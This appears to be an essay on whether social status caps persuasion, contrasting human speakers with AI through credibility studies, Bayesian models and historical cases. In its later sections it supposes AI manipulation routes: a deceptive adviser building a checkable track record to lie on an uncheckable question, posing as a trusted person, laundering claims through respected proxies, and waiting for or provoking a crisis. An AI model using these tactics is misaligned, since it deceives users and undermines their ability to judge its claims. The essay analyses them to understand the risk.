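# Social status as a limit on persuasion by people and AI, and the evidence on tailored messages

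## The claim that status limits persuasion, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, favours or does through communication, without force or payment. Psychologists have studied it with experiments since the middle of the twentieth century, and from early on they studied the speaker as well as the message. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, summarise work from 1953 in which the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues listed what makes a message effective. The list included the message's content, the audience's leanings, and the communicator's trustworthiness, apparent intentions, affiliations and ability to offer incentives.

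Some people worry that conversational AI could achieve "superpersuasion", the ability to persuade people much more effectively than the best human speakers can. A common reply is that words alone have limited power, because persuasion depends a good deal on who is speaking. The blog post *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that an AI cannot give anyone money, exciting experiences or social status through intelligence alone, and that a mother can get her child to send flowers on Mother's Day but the chatbot Claude cannot. If this is right, an AI with no rank, reputation or relationships has a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how persuasive it can be no matter how skilled it is with words.

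The same post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. This limit doesn't depend on the speaker's status, since ten words from a king would presumably fail too. The obstacle is the listener or the ten words, not the speaker's low rank. The philosopher Robin McKenna describes a similar limit in *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), arguing that people are fairly good at spotting those who do not have their interests at heart and that there may be a limit to how persuadable they are. The claim about status requires a more specific limit, one that rises with the speaker's standing.

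### The strong claim and the weak claim

E(s, m) is the effect of message m when a speaker of status s delivers it. The strong claim is that each status s has a limit C(s) that no message's effect can exceed, and that C(s) rises with s. The weak claim is only that E(s, m) rises with s when the message stays the same.

The weak claim, that status affects persuasion, does not imply the strong one, that status sets a ceiling on it. If status adds ten points to a message's effect, an unknown speaker with a twenty-point message beats a celebrity with a five-point message, and could do even better with a stronger message. Status might instead multiply the effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes high credibility as magnifying a message's persuasiveness and low credibility as weakening it. Even then, a speaker whose status halves the effect can make up for it with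 a message twice as good. Status sets a ceiling only if the multiplier falls to zero or if messages twice as good do not exist.

There is decent evidence for the weak claim. Kumkale and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that a credible source changed attitudes more than a less credible one, by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations right after the message, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. If attitudes on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a gap of roughly nine or ten points. The gap varied with what people already knew and how strongly they already felt. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of studies and also found conditions under which high credibility reduced persuasion. These findings suggest that standing usually helps by a moderate amount, but they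 bear little on whether it sets a ceiling on persuasion.

If the strong claim is true, an unknown person with a good case should reach a limit early. More evidence, better phrasing and more practice won't get them past it, though a respected person can still go further. Successive AI models should also reach a limit, however much they improve at everything else, and it should be lower than a human stranger's if people rank an AI below a stranger. If only the weak claim is true, the unknown person and the AI both start at a disadvantage but can overcome it.

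The premise that an AI has no standing is empirical and could stop being true. *Levels of superpersuasion* concedes that many people already seem to run their lives by Claude, and that the role of trusted adviser is a strong basis for persuasion. The strong claim is also hard to refute, because whatever an unknown speaker achieves, a defender can answer that the limit must be a little higher. To be worth testing, the claim has to specify the limit in advance, and the natural choice is what people of recognised standing achieve with the same audience.

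### Status, expertise, trustworthiness and relationship

Arguments about AI tend not to distinguish between the several things "standing" can mean. Social status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways of getting it. Prestige is the respect that people freely give someone for skill or knowledge, and dominance is rank that someone gains by making others afraid. The paper's example of prestige is the investor Warren Buffett, whose advice business leaders travel to Nebraska to hear. Its example of dominance is Henry Ford II, who reminded subordinates who contradicted him that his name was on the building. In groups of strangers working on a shared task, both prestige and dominance led to influence.

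Source credibility is the audience's perception of a speaker's expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is knowing the subject, or at least seeming to, and trustworthiness is being willing to say what one knows. A speaker can have one without the other, like a well-informed salesman who distorts the truth or an honest friend who knows nothing about pensions.

Credibility overlaps with status but is not the same thing. Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *We Trust The Statusful*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people mostly trust doctors, lawyers and fund managers because of their status, even though track records or incentive contracts would be a better guide. In informal polls, he found that people trusted prosecutors more than police and judges more than prosecutors. He may be right that people trust status by default, but the polls would also show this ranking if judges really were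 more reliable.

Brand and Mesoudi (2019) ran a better test in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*. They gave a 40-question general knowledge quiz to 30 existing groups of five people in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands and businesses. Each member then voted privately for a teammate to play a bonus round with £500 at stake. Members voted for those with the highest individual scores, although nobody had seen the scores. Ratings of prestige and dominance did not predict the votes. It was only a quiz, but people who knew each other and had a reason to choose well could identify who was knowledgeable without relying on rank.

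Relationship is distinct from both expertise and status. The mother in the flowers example needs neither, because her child knows her, expects to see her again and would mind her being sad, whereas anyone can close the laptop on Claude. A finding that friends persuade better than strangers would therefore not, by itself, be evidence about the effect of status.

Views can have status too. Marginal Revolution's *Very good sentences* (2021) quotes Hanson's observation that high-status people argue carefully with him when the elite consensus regards his view as reasonable, but otherwise offer weak, incoherent arguments. If that is typical, an unknown speaker gains some status by defending a respectable view.

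### Obedience, trade and manipulation

High-status people often get others to act without persuading them, since a person can obey an order without coming to believe anything new. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *What Is Authority?* that authority demands obedience and is incompatible with persuasion, which presupposes equality and works through argument. The standard illustration is Stanley Milgram's experiments, first reported in 1963. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* recounts that most of his participants were willing, on a scientist's orders, to give an innocent person what they thought were strong electric shocks.

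Deference is harder to classify. McKenna imagines someone who learns that a favourite political commentator thinks higher taxes will harm the economy, and immediately agrees. McKenna calls this influence but not persuasion, because persuasion has to be intentional and nobody set out to change this person's mind. That rule would exclude the influence that admired people have without trying, which may be a large part of the effect of status. It seems more useful to count any change of belief caused by a communication, even a bare statement of opinion, and to exclude compliance without belief. Cheng and colleagues describe both as effects of prestige, with people moving their opinions towards those of the person they admire and also going along with that person's wishes when they disagree.

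Trade means giving people something in return, as when an employer offers a salary or a car salesman offers a ride in a nice car. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that such exchanges may be most of what passes for persuasive power. If so, the argument shows what an AI without resources cannot get through trade, but not what it cannot get people to believe. Dominance can be excluded for the same reason, since it works through control over what people gain or lose. Once obedience and trade are set aside, the status that might limit persuasion is mostly prestige.

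Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, so that they cannot properly judge the reasons offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples of influence that neither offers good reasons nor coerces, such as charming someone into wanting to please you, exaggerating the advantages of a choice, or making someone feel guilty for preferring another. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) observes that some cases look like trickery and others like pressure, which makes a single definition hard to find.

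Scholars disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or its opposite. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) treats it as a kind of persuasion, partly because a person or an AI instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix honest and manipulative methods, and there may be no clear line between them. The selective use of true facts, for example, is hard to classify. In experiments, a ten-point change in attitude could come from sound evidence or an invented statistic, so researchers have to examine the messages separately to find out which it was.

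### How an experiment measures persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design that is now fairly standard. Each persuadee (a participant the experiment tries to persuade) first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rated the proposal again.

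Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a systematic difference afterwards must come from the conversation. The people who have the neutral chat are the control group. People's answers drift when they answer the same question twice, and some people may warm to any proposal after a pleasant 15-minute chat. Researchers subtract the control group's change to remove both effects. The remainder is the persuasive effect, usually reported in percentage points, where one point is a hundredth of the scale.

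In an invented example, 400 people rate a plan for free buses. Half talk to a persuader and half have a neutral chat. Both groups start at an average rating of 48. The first group ends at 56 and the second at 50, so the persuasive effect is 8 − 2 = 6 points.

A different sample of four hundred people would have given a slightly different figure. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.1 to 9.9 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. With two thousand people in each group, the interval narrows to between 4.8 and 7.2 points.

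The interval accounts for chance, but not for researchers choosing the analysis that gives the result they want. A team that measures twenty outcomes, none of which really changed, can expect about one of them to look significant at the usual 5% level. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can check the paper against the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered each of their four studies.

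A small average effect does not show that the largest possible effect is small. If the average is six points, everyone may have moved by six points, or one person in ten may have moved by sixty and the rest not at all. The experimenters cannot identify who moved, because nobody knows how a given person would have answered after the neutral chat. They also tried only one kind of message, for a few minutes. If the true average is six points, however, at least one person moved by six or more, so a proposed ceiling of four is wrong. Even a large average effect on bus fares would be little evidence about whether anyone could talk a person into a crime.

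The scale itself limits how much persuasion can be measured. However good the speaker is, someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most five points, while someone who starts at 40 can rise by up to sixty. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose starting agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those at the 75th percentile. They suspect that part of the difference arises because people who start higher have less room to rise. This limit of the scale could easily be mistaken for a limit on the speaker. For example, a popular politician may barely move loyal supporters because they already agreed.

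An experiment like this also does little to test the effect of status unless the researchers vary it on purpose, ideally by having speakers of different status deliver the same words. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers and did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human. They caution that an advantage over strangers may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

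### Why knowing the listener might matter

Tailoring, or personalisation, means fitting a message to what the speaker knows about the recipient. It is usually called microtargeting when a campaign or advertiser uses data about people to choose which message each of them gets. Tailoring might make up for a speaker's low status. A stranger who knows that you have a long commute and distrust the council can skip arguments that wouldn't persuade you, while a famous speaker addressing a crowd has to guess which arguments will work on each listener.

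Jones and Bergen give reasons to expect language models to be good at tailoring messages. A model can pick up cues from how someone writes, ask questions, keep the answers in memory and build the next message around them. It may also recognise an obscure version of a belief that an ordinary opponent has never met, and have a reply to it. Burtell and Woodside go further and state that persuasion is most effective when it is personal. But the figures they cite are customers' reports of frustration with impersonal recommendations and of greater willingness to buy again from companies that personalise, which are evidence of what customers like and do not directly show that personal messages are more persuasive.

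Advertisers and religious movements already adjust their appeals to different groups, and *Levels of superpersuasion* doubts that people differ enough for targeting individuals to gain much over targeting about a hundred profiles. To test this, an experimenter has to compare the tailored message with a good general one. A comparison with no message at all would count the effect the general message would have had anyway as an effect of tailoring. If the strong claim about status is true, even a perfectly tailored message from an unknown speaker should reach the same limit as the general one, only sooner.

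## Arguments for and against a limit set by status

The strong claim is nearly right about bare testimony, where a speaker asserts something and gives the listener nothing to check. How far the listener should change her mind then depends on what she thinks of the speaker, and hardly at all on the speaker's skill with words. Once the speaker can give reasons, status still matters, but much less.

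### Taking a speaker's word

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that your local hospital will close next year, and then a man tells you that it will. Let r be the probability that he is reliable, meaning that he knows whether the hospital will close and says it will if and only if that is true. If he is unreliable, he says it will close with probability a, whether or not it will.

If the hospital will close, the probability that he says so is r + (1 − r)a, since a reliable speaker certainly says it and an unreliable one might. If it will stay open, only an unreliable speaker would say it, so the probability is (1 − r)a. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable his statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

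Likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a) = 1 + r/((1 − r)a)

Under Bayes' rule, you multiply your odds by this ratio. A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 3, which makes the odds 3 to 9 and the belief 25%. Other speakers do better or worse:

| Speaker | r | a | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who may be guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 25% |
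| Trusted expert | 0.9 | 0.5 | 19 | 68% |
| Advocate who would say it regardless | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 18% |
| Stranger with no reason to make it up | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 | 40% |

The formula does not include eloquence, so the advocate brings your belief to 18% however well he speaks. Repeating himself does not help, because he would have done so anyway. Status matters only if you infer r or a from it, as people often do. A stranger with no obvious motive is more persuasive than an advocate you think equally likely to be reliable, so an AI that people regard as neutral could have an advantage over a campaigner.

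The limit depends on the claim as well as the speaker. If you had first put the chance of the closure at 0.1%, the trusted expert's word would raise your estimate only to about 2%.

An unlikely claim also makes the speaker seem less reliable. If r is the prior probability that he is reliable, h is your prior belief in the claim, and a is the probability that an unreliable speaker would make it, then the probability that he is reliable, once he has made the claim, is rh/(rh + (1 − r)a). For the stranger who may be guessing, this probability falls from 50% to 17%. It rises only if h is greater than a. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested a model of this kind, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and their participants' judgements supported it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) also treats opinions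 of the source and belief in the message as influencing each other. An unknown speaker with a startling claim would therefore do better to start with things the listener already half believes.

### Giving reasons the listener can check

Now suppose the man points to five facts that you can check yourself, such as that the hospital has stopped advertising jobs and that its lease runs out in the spring. Suppose each is 1.5 times as likely if the hospital is closing as if it isn't. Suppose also that they are independent, so once you know whether the hospital will close, learning one doesn't change how likely the others are. The ratios then multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Your odds become 7.6 to 9 and your belief about 46%, even if you don't trust him at all. Eight such facts would take you to 74%, which is further than the trusted expert's word alone would take you.

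The main weakness of the strong claim that status limits persuasion is that a speaker with enough good reasons can pass any limit that applies to his word alone. He is then limited only by running out of reasons. A mathematical proof is the extreme case, since a reader who can follow every step need not care who wrote it.

It matters whether the listener can check the facts. Suppose each of the five items has a 60% chance of being true if the hospital is closing and a 40% chance if it isn't, which is again a ratio of 1.5. An advocate recites all five, and you can't verify any of them. You think he is equally likely to report only true items or to recite all five whether or not they are true. His list then raises your probability that the hospital is closing from 10% to only 10.6%, because five convenient claims in a row mainly suggest that he is making them up. Much argument in conversation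 is like this, because few people look up the figures they hear, and a speaker's standing then matters about as much as it does for bare testimony.

Several reports from one source are also weaker evidence than the same number from separate sources. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives the mathematics for a listener who is unsure how accurate each source is. Reports from the same source all depend on its unknown accuracy, so they aren't independent evidence. For example, if you knew nothing about a source and it has since been right three times out of four, one report from it has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two agreeing reports from it have a ratio of about 3.3, while two agreeing reports from separate sources with that same record would have a ratio of 4.

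People increasingly check claims by asking an AI, but this may not be a reliable check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes over a million trials with six language models. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics presented in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes a model flagged the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. Invented evidence might therefore convince even a listener who checked it with an AI.

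True, verified facts can still mislead if the speaker has selected them. Suppose the man looked into twenty possible signs of closure, each with the same 60% and 40% chances, and told you about five that pointed his way. If the hospital is staying open, he can still expect to find eight such signs, and has about a 95% chance of finding at least five. His five facts therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, and should raise your estimate of the chance of closure from 10% to 10.5%. If you don't realise that he picked them from twenty, you will raise it to 46%, even after checking every fact. An unknown advocate can do this as well as a famous one. It may well count as manipulation too, because the listener cannot properly judge the reasons without knowing what the speaker left out.

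### Persuading a listener who knows what the speaker wants

Economists have studied the harder case in which the listener understands the speaker's motives and allows for them. Little (2023) reviews these models, in which the listener is fully rational, knows the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the listener can verify the message and whether the speaker can commit beforehand to a way of reporting.

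In cheap talk, the speaker can't commit and the listener can't verify what he says. He can say anything, and how much she learns depends on how far their interests agree. In disclosure models, the speaker still can't commit, but the listener can verify whatever he shows her, so his silence counts against him. If a house seller could easily show a clean survey and doesn't, the buyer should suspect that the survey was bad, whatever the seller's status.

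Kamenica and Gentzkow assume full commitment in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly.

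Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge would acquit all of them without an investigation, and would convict only the 30 guilty ones after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for three in seven of the innocent, which is another 30 people. When the judge sees that result, guilt is exactly 50% likely, and she convicts. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

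The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, however clever he is, because at least half of the defendants the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 are. In general, the highest possible chance of bringing a rational listener to some level of belief is her prior belief divided by that level. If she starts out thinking the hospital closure is 10% likely, a speaker has at most a one in five chance of convincing her that it is at least 50% likely. Her average belief across all possible results must stay at 10%, because any result that would raise it comes with a risk of one that would lower it. This is a real limit on persuasion, but it depends on the listener's prior belief and is the same for a king as for a chatbot.

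Credibility matters again if the prosecutor might not report honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders who are only partly credible. In one example, a central bank issues its official report with some probability, and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm reading it can't tell which of the two it has received.

The same idea gives a sharp limit when applied to the prosecutor. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the prosecutor replaced the real result with a finding of guilt. Tampering at that rate produces 14 false findings among the 70 innocent defendants. The prosecutor can make up for this with a stricter investigation that wrongly points to only 16 of the other 56, and he still gets 60 convictions. But once the chance of tampering is above three in seven, or about 43%, more than 30 innocent defendants will be found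 guilty however strict the real investigation is. The probability of guilt after such a finding is then always below 50%, so the judge convicts nobody.

So a moderate loss of credibility may leave a speaker just as persuasive, while a slightly larger one leaves him unable to persuade at all. This result is probably the best formal support for the strong claim. It holds only if the judge can't inspect the evidence herself, since tampering matters only if she has to rely on the prosecutor's report.

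### Finding the right evidence

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, the economist Wojtowicz (2024) argues that it can be very hard for a speaker who relies on reasons to find them. The speaker in the paper knows a list of facts, can reveal any of them, and must decide whether some selection would raise the listener's belief in a claim to a given level. Revealing everything that looks helpful may not work, because each fact can change what the others mean. For example, a sighting of the defendant near the crime scene looks bad for him until the jury hears that he works next door.

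Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. One can quickly work out what a listener who accepted a given selection of facts should believe. But no known method always finds a good selection quickly, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of facts. Thirty facts already allow more than a billion selections. Wojtowicz compares this to mathematical proof, which is also easier to check than to find. He suggests that the difficulty helps explain why law and public relations employ so many skilled people, and why an argument can change minds even when all its facts were already public.

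The printed proof mistakenly treats a group of sets with no element common to all of them as though no two of them overlapped. The theorem still holds, because one can prove it from the set cover problem, which asks whether a small number of sets can together include every item on a list. In this proof, each fact rules out several possibilities that are bad for the speaker, but also one that is good for him. He therefore has to rule out nearly all the bad possibilities with as few facts as he can, which is the set cover problem.

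Time and computing power help with a search like this, but status does not. If people with high status persuade better only because listeners trust them, an AI that is much better at finding evidence could overtake them on any question where listeners can inspect the evidence. However, the theorem is about the worst case, and many real cases are easy. In Wojtowicz's example, a speaker making a claim about an average can just report the most favourable measurements. A competent human can do that too, so an AI's advantage would be mostly speed. The model also assumes that listeners take the chosen facts at face value, and a listener who allowed for the speaker's selective choice of facts would be harder to persuade.

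### Vigilance towards speakers

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that listeners discount what strangers tell them because people have a set of mental abilities for avoiding being misinformed. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. *Trust, but Don't Verify* summarises their distinction between vigilance towards the source (who is speaking) and vigilance towards the content (whether the message is consistent). In the testimony formula, judging the source means estimating r and a.

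Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) extends the argument to propaganda and advertising, which he thinks change far fewer minds than people suppose. If he is right, an AI probably won't succeed just by talking to many people, because most of them will ask who is behind it and what it wants, and discount the message accordingly.

But Mercier and Sperber's work also contains an argument against the strong claim. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they propose that reasoning evolved largely to help people convince others who wouldn't take their word for something, and to help listeners evaluate the arguments they received. On that view, people argue because trust is limited, so it would be odd if arguments stopped working on listeners who didn't trust the speaker. Mercier and Sperber also expect speakers to be biased in choosing arguments, so the problem of selected evidence remains.

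Vigilance might work less well against AI. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that users can't see how a language model arrives at an answer, which makes vigilance less effective, and that a chatbot's cooperative tone may make people less critical. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites evidence that fluent answers often erode vigilance, and describes people who turn to AI because they regard other people as biased or unreliable. Eloquence may therefore matter by raising the listener's estimate of r. If an unknown speaker can sound reliable by speaking well, his low standing doesn't set a fixed limit on how much he can persuade.

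### Charismatic leaders and the limits of skill

A separate dispute is whether anyone, whatever their status, could be much more persuasive than the most persuasive people in history. Caplan's doubt that ten words could make him kill himself is part of this dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" who would win over even people with no inclination to join a cult.

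Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the most extreme case anyone has observed is no evidence of a maximum. By that reasoning, Socrates could have concluded that nothing gets colder than a winter's day in Athens. Experiments and theory support the value of absolute zero, but nobody has comparable grounds for treating Hubbard as the limit of persuasion. Alexander then described two leaders who he thought had gone further than Hubbard. Hitler joined a party of about 55 members and became dictator of Germany. Muhammad, a merchant, began by converting his own family and ruled Arabia by the time he died.

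Alexander's logic is right, but an observed record can be some evidence of a limit if many people have tried to beat it. Millions of preachers, politicians and salesmen have had strong reasons to be as persuasive as possible. If much better methods were easy to find, one of them might have found some. The record is weaker evidence of a limit on methods that no human could use, such as holding a different private conversation with each of a million people.

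His examples seem to count against a fixed limit set by status, since both men began with little formal power. But both had some standing from the start. Muhammad belonged to the Quraysh, the leading tribe of Mecca, and his uncle's protection mattered in the early years. He also later commanded an army, so he did not come to rule by persuasion alone. More importantly, both men gained standing as they gained followers. Their status might have limited whom they could persuade at each stage, but each success would have raised the limit for the next. So even if the strong claim is true at every moment, the limit may not hold back a patient speaker for long.

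Sceptics reply that the leaders' success depended more on circumstances than on ability. The Nazi Party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Hitler led the party in both elections, though he had presumably become a better speaker with practice. Steve Jobs was famously persuasive, but he had little influence beyond the computers and phones he sold. Such leaders could also reach mass audiences through street posters or televised product launches, which an AI confined to a chat window would lack.

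Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant, gained influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia. His case is quite good evidence that low birth need not prevent someone from influencing the most powerful people in a country. He had a kind of prestige as a reputed holy man, but he had acquired it without rank. The sceptics point out that the Tsarina was isolated and believed he could heal her haemophiliac son, and that less credulous men eventually murdered him, so his case is poor evidence that a skilled speaker can persuade anyone.

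The role of circumstance counts against unlimited persuasive skill more than it supports the strong claim. It suggests that an AI couldn't win over a country whenever it chose, but the AI might not need to. It could wait, try many places at once, or try to bring about a crisis. Lenin spent years without success before the First World War gave him his opportunity.

Even complete power over people doesn't seem to be enough to change their beliefs at will. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of notes on research into cults and prisoners of war, concludes that the classic brainwashing strategies don't work. Of the several thousand American prisoners held by the Chinese and North Koreans during the Korean War, only 21 refused to go home afterward. Their captors had an extreme form of dominance, controlling their food, sleep and company, but still converted very few. This counts against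 the idea that rank, at least when it is dominance, lets a speaker achieve far more than argument can, and against the idea that some known technique could make an AI irresistible.

Several other arguments are about skill alone. One is that persuasion might be more like noughts and crosses than chess, since people are unpredictable and resist when they notice pressure. Nobody can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because ordinary players already play it perfectly, whereas the best chess players are far better than ordinary good ones. Another is that evolution selected people for persuading each other but not for doing mathematics, so an AI may have less room to improve on them at persuasion. These arguments make a limit on skill more plausible, but they don't support a limit set by status, because they would apply as much to a president as to a stranger.

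The reply is that even the best human persuaders fail with most people, and different persuaders succeed with different people. A speaker who could imitate whichever persuader suited each listener would do better than any one of them. The speaker would need to know a lot about each listener, and whether such knowledge helps much is an empirical question about tailored messages.

Sceptics also doubt that anyone could train an AI to be extremely persuasive. A developer can check millions of answers to maths problems automatically, but measuring whether a message changed someone's mind takes a person and some time. Researchers are working on automated substitutes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) presents a simulated persuadee with a small network of related beliefs (an average of 3.45 across the 27 networks used). A language model breaks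 each message into separate points, software updates the network by treating each point as evidence for or against a few of the beliefs, and the language model writes a reply based on the updated network. The design allows for people's susceptibility to rhetoric, which the testimony formula leaves out. A developer could test persuasive messages by the million if simulators like this come to predict real people well, but otherwise an AI trained on them would mostly learn to persuade the simulator.

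### Money, useful advice and borrowed standing

The remaining argument for a limit is that an AI has no money, company or rank to offer, but this is about trade more than persuasion. Kamenica (2019) similarly distinguishes influence through incentives, such as payments or threats, from persuasion, which he defines as influencing behaviour by providing information.

People disagree about superpersuasion partly because they disagree about what counts as persuasion. Those who include bribery, blackmail and deception tend to think superpersuasion is obviously possible, while those who imagine only ordinary conversation find it hard to believe in. AIs also may not always lack resources to offer people. An AI that manages a business's accounts can pay people, and some users already treat chatbots as companions.

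Useful advice is probably a more important way for an AI to gain influence, because it builds the standing that testimony depends on. Suppose you think there is only a 10% chance that an AI is reliable, and that an unreliable one would be right half the time by luck. Each answer you check and find correct doubles the odds that the AI is reliable. After seven correct answers, the odds have risen from 1 to 9 to 128 to 9, or 93%, which is higher than the figure for the trusted expert in the table. The AI's unsupported claims would then carry more weight than the expert's.

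This calculation assumes that a source is either reliable about everything or unreliable about everything. But a deceptive adviser would answer small, checkable questions accurately and lie about a large one that the listener can't check. Con artists do this, and an AI that answers hundreds of questions a week for someone has far more chances to build a good record. So the listener should give less weight to a record on easily checked questions when the adviser has something to gain from one that is hard to check.

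The limited influence of human experts is a reason to expect less dramatic effects from AI persuasion. Politicians rely on technical advisers who know more than they do and often have their own agendas. These advisers influence decisions but cannot get whatever they want, and an AI might be in a similar position. The comparison is weaker if politicians can no longer follow the reasoning at all, or if the AI also summarises the objections to its own advice. In either case, the AI's influence comes from a reputation for competence. This supports the weak claim, that standing helps, but undermines the premise that an AI has no standing.

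An AI could also use someone else's standing. It might pose as a person the listener trusts, or convince a respected person who then speaks to everyone else. In the hospital example, a source who could move the public only from 10% to 25% directly could instead persuade a trusted expert, who would move the public to 68%. Speechwriters and political advisers influence the public this way without most people knowing their names.

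The AI, with its low standing, still has to persuade the proxy, and prominent people are probably warier than most because so many others want something from them. But the AI can approach many of them and needs only a few to agree. It can also choose people who already lean its way or who can check its reasons for themselves. The public should give the expert's statement full weight only if he checked those reasons. If he is just repeating what the AI told him, his statement is no more reliable than the AI's, but listeners who don't know where he got it will still move to 68%.

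## Laboratory experiments that vary who is speaking

Since about 1950, psychologists have tested the weak claim, that status makes a speaker more persuasive, by giving all participants the same text and changing only the name on it. The strong claim, that status limits how persuasive a speaker can be, is harder to test, and very few experimenters have tried, because they would have to keep strengthening a speaker's attempts until persuasion stopped increasing.

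### One article, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles. The articles were about whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether engineers could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas.

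Each article ended with the name of its supposed source, either one that most of the students trusted or one that few did. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In a survey five days earlier, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy. The survey also asked for their opinions on the four topics, among many unrelated questions. The students answered again right after reading and four weeks later, and 61 were present all three times.

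Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article and subtracted those in which it moved away. The net change was 28 of 122 cases (23.0%) for the trusted sources and 8 of 122 (6.6%) for the distrusted ones. Students scored about equally well on a quiz about the facts with either kind of source, so the source's name affected whether they accepted what they read but not how much they learned from it.

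| Topic | Net change, trusted source | Net change, distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Antihistamines | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The gap was widest for submarines, where a history student could check almost none of the writer's claims. On cinemas, a film gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. The difference was one student, but it suggests that a name most people distrust doesn't always make a message less persuasive.

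Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so the gap could mean that trusted names helped, that distrusted names hurt, or both. They thought it was mainly that distrusted names hurt. If they were right, someone unknown to readers might have done almost as well as Oppenheimer, because they would not have had Pravda's terrible reputation.

### Asking for more than the audience will accept

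The closest thing to a direct test of whether status limits persuasion is an experiment that varies both who advocates a view and how extreme that view is. If status sets a limit, an ordinary speaker should be able to shift an audience's opinion only by a certain amount, however extreme the view he advocates, and an eminent speaker should be able to shift it further.

Early experiments conflicted on whether very different views persuade people. According to Nemecek's *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (1985), Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found in 1957 that people moved most towards views moderately different from their own and hardly at all towards very different ones. But in 1960, Philip Zimbardo found that students moved more when a close friend's opinion differed more from their own.

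Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, thought that the source explained the conflict. They reasoned from cognitive dissonance theory that disagreeing with a writer makes a reader uncomfortable, and that she tries to relieve the discomfort. She can't argue with an essay, so she must either change her mind or decide that the writer is no good. An unknown writer with an outlandish view is much easier to dismiss than a great authority.

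In one experiment, participants ranked stanzas of obscure poetry and then read an essay that praised a stanza they had ranked low. The supposed author was either the poet T. S. Eliot or Agnes Stearns, a student at a teachers' college in Mississippi. Eliot's influence grew as his disagreement with the reader went from small to moderate, and did not fall significantly when the disagreement became large. Stearns's influence grew and then fell as her disagreement with the reader increased.

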